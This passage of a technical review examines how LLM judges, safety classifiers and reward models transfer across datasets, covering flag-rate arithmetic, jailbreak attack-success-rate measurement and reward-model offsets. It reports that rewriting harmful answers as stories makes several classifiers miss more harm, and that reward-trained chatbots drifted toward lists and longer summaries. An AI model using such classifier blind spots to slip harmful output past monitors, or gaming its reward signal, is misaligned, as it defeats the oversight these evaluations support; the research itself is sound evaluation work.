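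A team can also keep the judge's weights fixed and train a small correction on top. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) trained such corrections to predict how human ratings are distributed. When moved to another benchmark, the corrections still improved on the uncorrected judge, but their average error was 0.850, compared with 0.473 for corrections trained on that benchmark. Dirichlet calibration, a simpler method that adjusts only the judge's output probabilities, transferred better, with an error of 0.732. These results are preliminary and cover seven benchmarks, but they suggest that corrections fitted more closely to one dataset transfer less well to others.

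## Safety classifiers outside the data they were validated on

Like fine-tuned judges, safety classifiers can do worse on unfamiliar text. Developers validate them on particular datasets, and operators then apply them to other models' answers, other topics and other writing styles. The drop in accuracy is easy to overlook because safety teams often report only the share of texts that the classifier flags. That share depends on the classifier's error rates as well as on how many of the texts are harmful, and the error rates can change between datasets.

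### Flag rates and harm rates

Sensitivity is the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless texts that it leaves alone. Together with the true share of harmful texts, they determine the flag rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 5 percent of a chatbot's answers are harmful and that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The classifier correctly flags 4.5 percent of all answers and wrongly flags 9.5 percent, so the flag rate is 14 percent. If specificity is only 0.8 on a new topic, the false alarms double to 19 percent and the flag rate rises to 23.5 percent, even though 5 percent of the answers are still harmful. A team that corrected the flag rate for classifier errors but still assumed a specificity of 0.9 would conclude that about 17 percent of the answers were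 harmful.

Equal flag rates can mislead too. Suppose the classifier's sensitivity is 0.5 and its specificity 0.95 in Hindi, and 20 percent of the Hindi answers are harmful. Of all the Hindi answers, it correctly flags 10 percent and wrongly flags 4 percent. The flag rate is again 14 percent, although harmful answers are four times as common as in the first example.

When harm is rare, the flag rate depends mostly on specificity. In the first example, lowering specificity by 0.1 raised the flag rate by 9.5 percentage points, whereas lowering sensitivity by 0.1 would reduce it by only half a point. A classifier could therefore miss many more harmful answers with almost no change in its flag rate. The same drop in specificity also lowered precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, from 32 to 19 percent.

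### Human checks of jailbreak results

Jailbreaks are attempts to make a chatbot answer a request it should refuse. Safety researchers who test them usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a classifier flags at least one of the chatbot's answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Leo Schwinn's group at the Technical University of Munich and colleagues in Montreal compared such flags with human labels.

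The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and tried five attack methods on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. Paid annotators did about two-thirds of the rating. The researchers checked 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts.

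Four classifiers from 2024 then judged the answers: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. The researchers measured accuracy on 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless for each attack and model, so guessing would score 50 percent. The average accuracy was 57 percent according to the paper's text and 53 percent according to a figure caption.

Accuracy also varied with the attack, the topic and the model that wrote the answer. On answers to requests without a jailbreak, HarmBench's classifier was right 45 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. A different threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUC for Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and random scores would give 0.5.

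However, these figures don't describe ordinary traffic, because people labeled only answers that another classifier, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. They rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205, or about 78 percent, harmless (the paper swaps the two percentages). StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the sample. The sample also lacked the plain refusals that a classifier easily gets right.

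An invented example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose a first classifier wrongly flags 60 of 950 harmless answers, and a second wrongly flags 40 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 890. The second classifier correctly passes about 95 percent of all the harmless answers, but if people label only the 60 that the first one flagged, it will appear to pass only 33 percent.

The selection also makes it hard to say what caused the low accuracy. The researchers attribute it to shifts in attack, model and topic, but among Llama's answers, those to plain requests were some of the hardest to classify, so jailbreaks can't be the whole explanation. Differences in accuracy within the dataset are better evidence that such shifts matter, since every answer went through the same selection.

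Judged against the annotators' labels, only 22 percent of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were correct. Strict labeling doesn't explain the low figure, because the annotators judged whether the model was trying to comply, and an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

### Correcting the attack success rate

False alarms inflate the success rate most for attacks that make many attempts. Suppose that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer and that a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of its answers. An attack that tries each request once will appear to succeed on 1 percent of requests. If it tries each request 100 times and the false alarms are independent, it will appear to succeed on 63 percent:

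1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

Schwinn's group corrects for this with the precision of the flags:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

Suppose one attack has a reported success rate of 90 percent and a precision of 0.2, and another has a success rate of 50 percent and a precision of 0.6. Multiplying each rate by its precision gives corrected rates of 18 and 30 percent, which reverses their order. The researchers found such a reversal with Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. It had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

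The correction is crude, because it treats each success as if it rested on a single flagged answer. If a request has n flagged answers and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − precision)<sup>n</sup>

If the classifier's precision is 22 percent and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged answer is actually harmful is 22 percent with one flagged answer, 71 percent with five and 92 percent with ten. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. The real gain is probably smaller, because answers to the same request are often similar and may trigger the same false alarm. The correction also ignores harmful answers that the classifier missed, and it needs a separate estimate of precision for each attack and model.

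Adding classifiers is a poor substitute for human labels here. When three of the four classifiers misjudged an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too, and for three of the four, accuracy on such answers was only 17 to 30 percent. On some requests, the classifiers were almost unanimous and wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70 percent, but a benchmark restricted to those requests barely tests the kinds of harm that are hard to classify.

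Some comparisons hold when the judge changes. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found only moderate agreement between six judges on individual answers, but the paper's own defense against jailbreaks ranked first under all six.

### The same answer in another style

An answer's style can affect the verdict even if nobody is trying to mislead the classifier. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person then labeled the new versions without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels matched at least 99 percent of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the answers were.

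The table shows the error rates for the original answers and the stories.

| Classifier | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, story | Harmless answers flagged, original | Harmless answers flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

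The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on few answers. The largest increase in missed harm, 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, is 12 answers out of 50, and WildGuard's increase is five answers. The effect also depended on the style. News reports raised the share of harmful answers that HarmBench's classifier missed to 24 percent, while bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers.

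HarmBench, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged fewer of both the harmful and the harmless stories, so part of the change is that they were less strict. But HarmBench's accuracy also fell from 83 to 75 percent, which suggests that it was worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones at its usual threshold.

Using these error rates in the flag rate formula, if 5 percent of answers were harmful, HarmBench's classifier would flag about 25 percent of all answers in the original style and 16.5 percent when they were written as stories. A chatbot that tended to answer in stories would therefore look safer than one that gave the same information plainly.

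### Trained on one dataset, tested on another

Researchers often measure how well a classifier transfers to new data with the F1 score, whose formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 can fall on a new dataset even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, F1 is 0.90 if half the texts are harmful but only 0.56 if 7 percent are, because false alarms then outnumber correct flags.

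The next table compares classifiers on four datasets of prompts, with F1 as a percentage. The two probes come from *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025). A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input instead of the text. The linear probe adds up the activations with learned weights, and the polynomial probe also uses combinations of them. The other results come from a workshop paper, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026). It compares its own classifier, HERALD, with four guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers, but identifies the guard models only by letters. HERALD tracks how a signal of harm develops across a model's layers.

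| Classifier | Trained on | WildGuardMix | Aegis | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | WildGuardMix | 86.9 | – | 46.3 | 66.3 |
| Polynomial probe | WildGuardMix | 88.5 | – | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| HERALD, Llama 8B | WildGuardMix | 86.3 | 84.1 | 64.9 | 69.5 |
| HERALD, OLMo2 7B | WildGuardMix | 87.9 | 88.7 | 74.6 | 73.1 |
| Guard A | Not stated | 74.8 | 70.2 | 52.9 | 77.4 |
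| Guard B | Not stated | 57.1 | 75.8 | 66.4 | 75.9 |
| Guard C | Not stated | 82.9 | 86.2 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| Guard D | Not stated | 86.8 | 88.4 | 78.9 | 81.5 |

All four classifiers trained on WildGuardMix scored much lower on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, but the two HERALD versions did about as well on Aegis as on WildGuardMix. The choice of dataset can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Guard A beat Guard B by 18 points on WildGuardMix and lost to it by 13.5 on ToxicChat. Since the two papers may have calculated F1 differently, small differences between their results mean little.

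Oldfield and colleagues also report the polynomial probe's error rates, which help explain the drops. The flag rates in the last column come from putting these error rates into the formula.

| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Sensitivity | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 7% | 82% | 8% | 44% | 13% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 90% | 32% | 56% | 50% |

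The researchers attribute the low precision mainly to datasets that define harm differently, but in ToxicChat much of it is due to the rarity of harmful prompts. If 31 percent of ToxicChat's prompts were harmful and the probe's error rates stayed the same, precision would be 82 percent instead of 44. Rarity explains less of the low precision on OpenAI Moderation, where the probe flagged almost a third of the harmless texts.

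The probe's flag rate was also well above the true share of harmful texts in both datasets. The flag rates differ by 37 percentage points, while the shares labeled harmful in the datasets differ by 24, so comparing flag rates would overestimate the difference between the datasets.

The polynomial probe also caught all 200 prompts in a test set from HarmBench, but every prompt in that set was harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have done equally well. Accuracy can also make a classifier look better than it is when most texts are harmless. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 73.1 percent of 1,391 conversations with AI companions, but 971 of the conversations were safe, so calling every one safe would have scored 69.8 percent. The paper's own guard, trained for such conversations, reached only 73.5 percent on this dataset.

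### Missed harm and different definitions

A classifier may contradict a dataset's labels because it fails to recognize harm or because the labelers used a different standard for harm. The classifier's disagreement with the labels on the stories is an example of the first problem, since people gave the stories the same labels as the original answers.

Some errors on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat seem to come from different definitions of harm. The polynomial probe flagged a request for bikini wallpapers and a request for a love story in which the girl dies, both labeled harmless. Oldfield and colleagues consider the probe's verdicts on their examples reasonable. A strict policy might well forbid the wallpapers, but the love story looks more like an ordinary false alarm. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so these don't show how many of the errors come from different definitions.

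Labeling the same images under different rules isolates the effect of the definition of "unsafe". *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan et al., 2026) does this with about 60 pairs of images, each made up of an unsafe image and a copy edited to remove the unsafe detail. People labeled the images under five policies, ranging from policy 1, which allows everything, to policy 5, which prohibits even a picture of a couple embracing and under which 59 percent of the images count as unsafe.

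The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that accepts images and text, on labels from one policy at a time. They then tested it under all five policies, with the text of the policy being tested in the prompt. The table gives F1 as a percentage, except for policy 1, which has no unsafe images and is scored by accuracy instead. Scores are comparable only within a column because the share of unsafe images differs between policies.

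| Fine-tuned on | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The model trained on policy 1 classified every image as safe, but its training data contained no unsafe images. Training on policy 4 is a fairer test. It raised the score on that policy by about 3 points but lowered the score on policy 5 by 12, even though the prompt stated the stricter rules.

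After training on policy 5, the model scored only 7 points lower on policy 1 and 1 point lower on policy 2 than the original model, though Piao and colleagues describe these drops as severe. The scores on policies 3 and 4 rose slightly. A classifier trained under one policy can therefore still be useful under a similar one.

Piao's team also tested QwenGuard-7B, an existing image guard trained on the LlavaGuard dataset. The table compares it with Qwen2.5-VL before safety training and with a model the team trained on the same data by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts instead of having the model imitate example answers. SafeEditBench is the team's benchmark with the five policies.

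| Model | LlavaGuard | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 |

QwenGuard beat the general model by 27 points on LlavaGuard and trailed it by 16 on SafeEditBench. The edits and changed policies in SafeEditBench are more likely causes of this loss than unfamiliar subjects, because the researchers built the benchmark from LlavaGuard's test images. A model trained with reinforcement learning transferred much better to UnsafeBench, but on SafeEditBench it still scored slightly below the model without safety training.

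Adding policies to a safety classifier's training data doesn't necessarily help it much on other datasets. In *UniGuard* (2026), training on policies from one text benchmark raised a small guard model's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but improved its scores on two others only slightly.

The two problems need different remedies. If a classifier misses harmful stories, its developers can add labeled stories to the training data. If the dataset allows something the classifier's training policy prohibited, adding examples labeled under that policy would only reinforce the disagreement. The team would have to label examples under the dataset's policy or use a classifier that can follow a written policy.

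### Where transfer holds

Some classifiers work well outside their training data. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents guard models trained on safety examples specific to Southeast Asian cultures and no general safety datasets. On general benchmarks, the 12-billion-parameter version beat Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, a general-purpose guard model, at classifying prompts and was 0.6 points behind at classifying answers. In preliminary tests, adding general safety data improved results on general benchmarks but worsened them on the cultural material.

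The researchers measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and sensitivity across all thresholds. Like AUC, it measures how well the guard ranks texts, so it doesn't show that one threshold suits both kinds of data.

A classifier that works well across datasets may also be much worse at judging answers than prompts. *BabelSafe* (2026) reports that a guard trained only on its multilingual benchmark performed consistently well on six existing benchmarks. On BabelSafe itself, however, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 98 percent of the harmful prompts in their basic form but only 45 percent of the harmful answers. It raised almost no false alarms on answers to offset those misses, so the share of answers it flagged would be far below the share that were harmful.

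### Confidence on unfamiliar text

Many classifiers give a probability with their verdict, and a team could use it to decide which verdicts to check. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, so that verdicts given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the verdicts into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

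ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose half of a classifier's verdicts have a confidence of 95 percent but are right only 75 percent of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 60 percent and are right 60 percent of the time. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found that several guard models tended to be overconfident, and that their calibration got worse on jailbreaks and on answers from different chatbots.

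More recent results also suggest that good classification doesn't guarantee reliable confidence. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers on benchmarks held out from training, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, which had the lowest average ECE (0.0875). Qwen3Guard also made substantially more wrong verdicts with over 90 percent confidence than LLaDA-Guard did. This supports the finding of overconfidence, but results on held-out benchmarks alone can't show that unfamiliar data caused it.

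A second model can't easily supply the missing confidence estimates. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct and tested them on 13 datasets held out from training. Even the best-calibrated combination of predictor and guard had an expected calibration error of 0.206, meaning the predicted confidence differed from the guard's actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The predictions were still better calibrated than assuming that every verdict was correct.

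Poor calibration matters most when a classifier's confidence determines how closely a text gets checked. To save computation, the polynomial probe that Oldfield and colleagues built can start with a simple linear calculation and add more complex terms only if the result is uncertain. On WildGuardMix, this often matched the full probe with slightly more computation than a linear one. But if the linear calculation is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar text, the probe stops before computing the terms that might have corrected it. Human reviewers also miss confident mistakes if they see only the uncertain cases.

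## Reward models trained separately

A safety classifier's labels give its scores a reference point, at least on the training data. A reward model's scores usually have none, because the model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The lack of a reference point matters when comparing average scores between datasets or reward models, but not for the main use described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), which is to adjust a language model so that its answers score higher.

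### The missing zero point

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and rates competitors from the results of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>)

A gap of 0 points means a 50 percent chance that the rater prefers the first answer, a gap of 1 means 73 percent, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. Training adjusts r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

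Now add a number c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. The number can differ from prompt to prompt. The gap between two answers to the same prompt becomes

(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to a reward model's scores changes neither its predicted preferences between responses to the same prompt nor its training loss. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls the model underdetermined. The c(x) that a training run ends up with depends on things other than the preference data, such as the random starting weights.

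Suppose a reward model's scores for a chatbot's answers average 1.5 on dataset A and 0.5 on dataset B, so the chatbot seems better at A. Subtracting 2 from every score on A's prompts changes the averages to −0.5 and 0.5, and the chatbot then seems better at B. Both sets of scores imply the same preference between any two answers to the same prompt, so no amount of such preference data could show which dataset the chatbot does better on. In measurement invariance terms, each prompt has its own free intercept.

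The offset cancels if two chatbots answer the same prompts and one reward model scores all the answers. If the chatbots average 1.5 and 1.0 on dataset A, the subtraction changes their averages to −0.5 and −1.0, and the gap is still half a point. But the prompts have to be the same. If one chatbot fails to answer a tenth of them and the team drops only its missing answers, the offsets for those prompts remain in the other chatbot's average.

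Picking the best of several answers to one prompt is safe for the same reason. But keeping every answer that scores above 1, regardless of prompt, will select too many answers from prompts with high offsets.

Offsets also interfere with combining reward models. Suppose one of three models scores all answers to a prompt ten points lower than the others. The minimum of the three scores is then always that model's score, so the other two have no influence. Averaging the three scores still ranks the answers sensibly, because the offsets shift every answer's average by the same amount.

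### Why some models spread scores more widely

A one-point gap can mean different things in two reward models, even with a fixed zero point. The Bradley-Terry model ties the size of a gap to how consistently raters prefer one answer to the other, so the spread of scores depends on the raters as well as the answers.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, simulated more and less careful raters by having them pick the better answer with probability

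σ(b × true gap)

where a higher b means a more careful rater. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly learns b times the true reward, plus an offset. In the experiments b ran from 0.5 to 10, which produced wrong labels in 38 to 5 percent of cases. With unlimited data, the most careful raters would therefore produce scores with 20 times the spread of the least careful raters' scores, for the same answers in the same order.

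Other errors change large and small score gaps by different factors. Suppose raters reverse 20 percent of their choices at random. An answer that should win 95 percent of the time then wins 77 percent, and the score gap that fits its win rate falls from 2.94 to 1.21. For an answer that should win 60 percent of the time, the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. The large gap shrinks to 41 percent of its size and the small one to 59 percent, so no single multiplier converts one scale into the other.

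Longer training can also spread the scores further apart. Most pairs have only one label, so the model can always lower its loss, −log σ(gap), by widening the gap in favor of the winning answer. If all pairs had the same gap, an average loss of 0.3 would correspond to a gap of 1.05 points and a loss of 0.1 to a gap of 2.25. Continuing to train could double the spread without changing the order of any two answers. Regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, tends to narrow the gaps.

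The spread matters for training a chatbot as well as for reporting its scores. Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving that penalty, so a penalty that works with one reward model may be far too weak or too strong with another.

### When more data would help

Under certain conditions, separately trained reward models should converge given enough data. Sun and colleagues proved that, for most answers the data cover, the error in the predicted reward gap between two answers shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows. They summarize this as the estimated reward converging to the true reward up to an additive constant.

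The proof assumes that an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, captures everything about the prompt and the answer that affects the reward, and that the reward varies smoothly with these numbers. The raters must follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The reward network must have bounded and mostly zero weights, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. The compared answers also can't be too far apart in reward, because when one answer wins almost every time, the results of the comparisons are nearly the same whether the gap is 6 points or 8.

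The theorem allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. If the training data included enough of these to link all the prompts, only one constant would remain undetermined, and averages on datasets A and B would be comparable. But developers usually collect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant for each prompt. Pooling several preference datasets doesn't solve the problem, because each comparison still involves only one prompt.

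Convergence may also be extremely slow. The main term of the error bound shrinks with the number of comparisons n as n<sup>−a</sup>, and a gets smaller as the embedding gets longer. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, and with moderately favorable values for the theorem's other parameters, a is about 0.002, so doubling the data would lower this term by about 0.1 percent. Real reward models probably learn much faster than this worst case, but the theorem guarantees little about a model trained on 50,000 pairs.

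Training a reward model to compare answers across prompts could in theory make its scores comparable between prompts. When Sun and colleagues trained on such comparisons, their reward models became better at picking the best of 500 answers, especially when the answers to each prompt in training were too similar to give informative comparisons. But they tested only choices among answers to the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that average scores became comparable between prompts.

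Another weakness is that the labels came from an existing reward model instead of people. If that model had learned only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, its scores would have included an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and those offsets would have determined many of the labels across prompts. Human raters would avoid this problem but would have to answer strange questions, such as whether a recipe is better as a recipe than a proof is as a proof.

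### Fixing the zero point during training

A developer can choose the offset by adding a small penalty to the training loss. Eisenstein and colleagues used

η × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one and η was 0.01. Moving both scores by the same amount doesn't affect the Bradley-Terry loss, so the penalty alone decides where they end up. It is lowest when the two scores are equally far above and below zero. Scores of 5 and 3, for example, would become 1 and −1. The gap of 2 points is unchanged.

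Sun and colleagues tested a different kind of reward model that also removes the free offset. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict, from each answer alone, whether it had won or lost its comparison. If each prompt contributes one winner and one loser, the training loss for that prompt is again lowest when the two scores are equally far from zero. The classifiers generally beat the Bradley-Terry models at picking answers, though the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

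Both methods assume that the labeled answers are equally good on average for every prompt. If the answers in the medical data came from a better chatbot than those in the legal data, a medical answer would have to be better than a legal one to earn the same score. The zero point is no longer arbitrary, but it depends on the quality of the training answers for each kind of prompt, so the scores may not measure what the team wants to compare.

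Some reward models don't have this problem because they were trained on separate ratings of each answer, for instance for toxicity or factual accuracy. The ratings set their zero point, as they do for COMET, though different raters may still use the scale differently.

### Adjusting the scores afterwards

A team can adjust the scores of an existing reward model. In an invented example, a second reward model has the same preferences as the one that gave averages of 1.5 and 0.5, but it subtracts 2 points from scores on A's prompts and then doubles every score. The team also has a fixed reference answer to each prompt. Under the first model, the reference answers average 1.0 on A and −0.5 on B. The gaps between the scores of the chatbot's answers and the reference answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on both datasets.

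| | A, first model | B, first model | A, second model | B, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Minus the reference answer's score | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Also divided by the standard deviation of the gaps | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Win rate against the reference answer | 69% | 84% | 69% | 84% |

Subtracting the reference answer's score removes the offset exactly, because the offset is part of both scores. Under both reward models, the chatbot now has a larger lead on B. But the reference answers must be equally good on both datasets for this to show that the chatbot is better at B. If a weak model wrote them and was especially bad at B's topic, any chatbot would seem to excel there.

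A single reference answer may also be unusually good or bad for its prompt. *Centring* reduces this problem by subtracting the average score of several answers to the same prompt. These answers have to come from a fixed pool, because subtracting the chatbot's own average for each prompt would make its average score 0 on every dataset.

*Standardizing* also divides by the spread. In the table, the team applied it to the gaps, after the offsets had canceled. Standardizing the raw scores of a whole dataset works less well because their spread includes the offsets. Suppose answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 under two reward models, but the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The total standard deviations are then 2.24 and 1.12, so a gap between two answers that was 1 point in both models becomes 0.45 in the first and 0.89 in the second.

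Standardizing within each prompt avoids this but exaggerates trivial differences. If three answers to a simple question score 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and three answers to a hard one score −2, 0 and 2, both sets become −1, 0 and 1.

*Quantile matching* is the percentile matching tried on the student essays, with another reward model in place of the human graders. If both models score the same pool of answers, it can undo a curved change of scale such as the one that random labeling errors produce. It assumes that both models rank the answers in the same order. This is rarely true when the pool covers many prompts, because the models' offsets differ from prompt to prompt, which changes how answers to different prompts rank against each other. Matching the scores on dataset A to those on dataset B would be a mistake, because it would give both the same distribution of scores even if the chatbot was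 much better at one of them.

Win rates make the weakest assumption about the scale because they depend only on which answer scores higher. An offset, a wider spread or a curve that keeps the answers in the same order leaves them unchanged. However, they ignore the size of the gaps. A chatbot that beats the reference by 0.1 points on 60 percent of prompts and loses by 3 points on the rest wins more often but has a lower average score. The opponent also has to be equally strong on both datasets, just as the reference answer does.

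None of these adjustments can make two reward models agree on which of two answers to a prompt is better. How often separately trained models disagree on this has to be measured experimentally.

### Same data, different random seeds

In the most systematic experiment, from 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues used small versions of Google's T5 language model. They pretrained the model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model as a reward model five times per task, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task, trained on the same preferences.

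The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The researchers then had each one pick the best of 16 new answers to a prompt and counted how often two models picked the same answer. Random picks would match 6 percent of the time.

| Task and model size | Accuracy, with standard deviation | Same pick, different pretraining | Same pick, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 45% | 70% |
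| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 39% | 65% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 40% | 57% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 41% | 62% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 41% | 58% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 44% | 55% |

Two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers more than half the time, and larger models didn't clearly agree more often. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, so some of a reward model's preferences come from its base model rather than the preference data.

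Some of these disagreements are harmless, because two of the 16 answers may be about equally good. To see how much the disagreements mattered, the researchers scored each model's pick with the other reward models. For the largest models on summaries, a random answer had an average reward of 0.67. The best of 16 scored 2.45 with the model that picked it, 2.26 with models that had the same pretraining, and 2.02 with models that had different pretraining. The gain over a random answer was therefore only about three-quarters as large when measured with the last group as it appeared with the model that made the pick.

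The answers a reward model ranks highest are more likely to be ones it overrates, so their scores tend to regress to the mean when another model rescores them. Reward models built on the same base model share some of these errors and repeat part of the overestimate. A chatbot tuned on one reward model will therefore look better under that model than under others, much as translation systems tuned on COMET look better under COMET than under other metrics.

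Reward models disagreed more when a chatbot was trained on one than when one was only used to pick among the chatbot's answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the rank correlation between reward models fell during training, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot was weak. With the smallest reward models, the summaries' average score from a much larger reward model rose from −0.97 at the strongest penalty to −0.40 at a medium one, then fell to −1.78 at the weakest.

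Even the larger model may have scored the outputs too highly, since it was trained on the same preferences. Comparisons by PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, showed more cases in which further training made the outputs worse.

### Averages of several reward models

Combining reward models reduced the errors that came from a single seed. The researchers used the average score from five of the largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then measured how often that pick beat an ordinary summary. It won 90.0 percent of the time when the five models had different pretraining and 87.3 percent when they shared it, compared with 85.3 percent when a single reward model made the pick.

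As with juries of judges, averaging didn't remove the errors the models shared. On the dialogue task, about half of the chatbot's answers contained lists after training with the combined reward, and the same was true for three of the five individual reward models. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data contained lists, which were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. On the summary task, training with the combined reward doubled the length of the summaries. Agreement between separately trained reward models is therefore weak evidence that a high score is deserved, especially for answers unlike those in the training data.

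### Ten scores for the same answer

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured how much the scores themselves differ with a current type of base model. They partly trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2B, then froze the base and trained ten output layers on top of it with the same preferences. Each output layer, or head, computes a weighted sum of the model's 2,048 internal values, using its own weights.

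This design shows how the offsets can arise. In the simplest form of training, each update to a head's weights is proportional to the difference between the internal values for the preferred and the rejected answer. Any value that is the same for both, such as one that reflects the prompt's topic, cancels out. Its weight keeps its random starting value, so each head adds a different amount to all answers on that topic.

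The researchers scored preferred answers from four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers about chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. In each part, the median variance in an answer's score across the ten heads was above 3.8, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. A gap of 2 points between two answers would mean raters prefer the better one 88 percent of the time, so two heads' scores for the same answer can easily differ by more than the gap between a good answer and a bad one.

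The score gap between preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially from head to head. Banerjee and colleagues correctly conclude that the heads differ by more than a constant. They also conclude that the heads have learned different preferences, but this doesn't follow, because heads that differed only in the spread of their scores would also produce different gaps. For example, one head could give a pair a gap of 2 points and another a gap of 4 while both prefer the same answer. To show that the heads rank answers differently, one would have to count how often two heads prefer different answers.

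However, the experiment probably understates how much fully separate reward models would differ, because the heads share all their internal values. The T5 results suggest that using a different base model adds considerable disagreement.

Banerjee and colleagues use the variance between heads to make chatbot training more cautious, penalizing the chatbot more for moving away from its original behavior where the heads disagree. This is reasonable, but they calculate the variance from the raw scores, which includes arbitrary differences in the heads' zero points. The chatbot may then learn too little on prompts where the heads agree about which answers are better but have different zero points. Using the variance of the gaps between answers' scores, or of centred scores, would avoid this.

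### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

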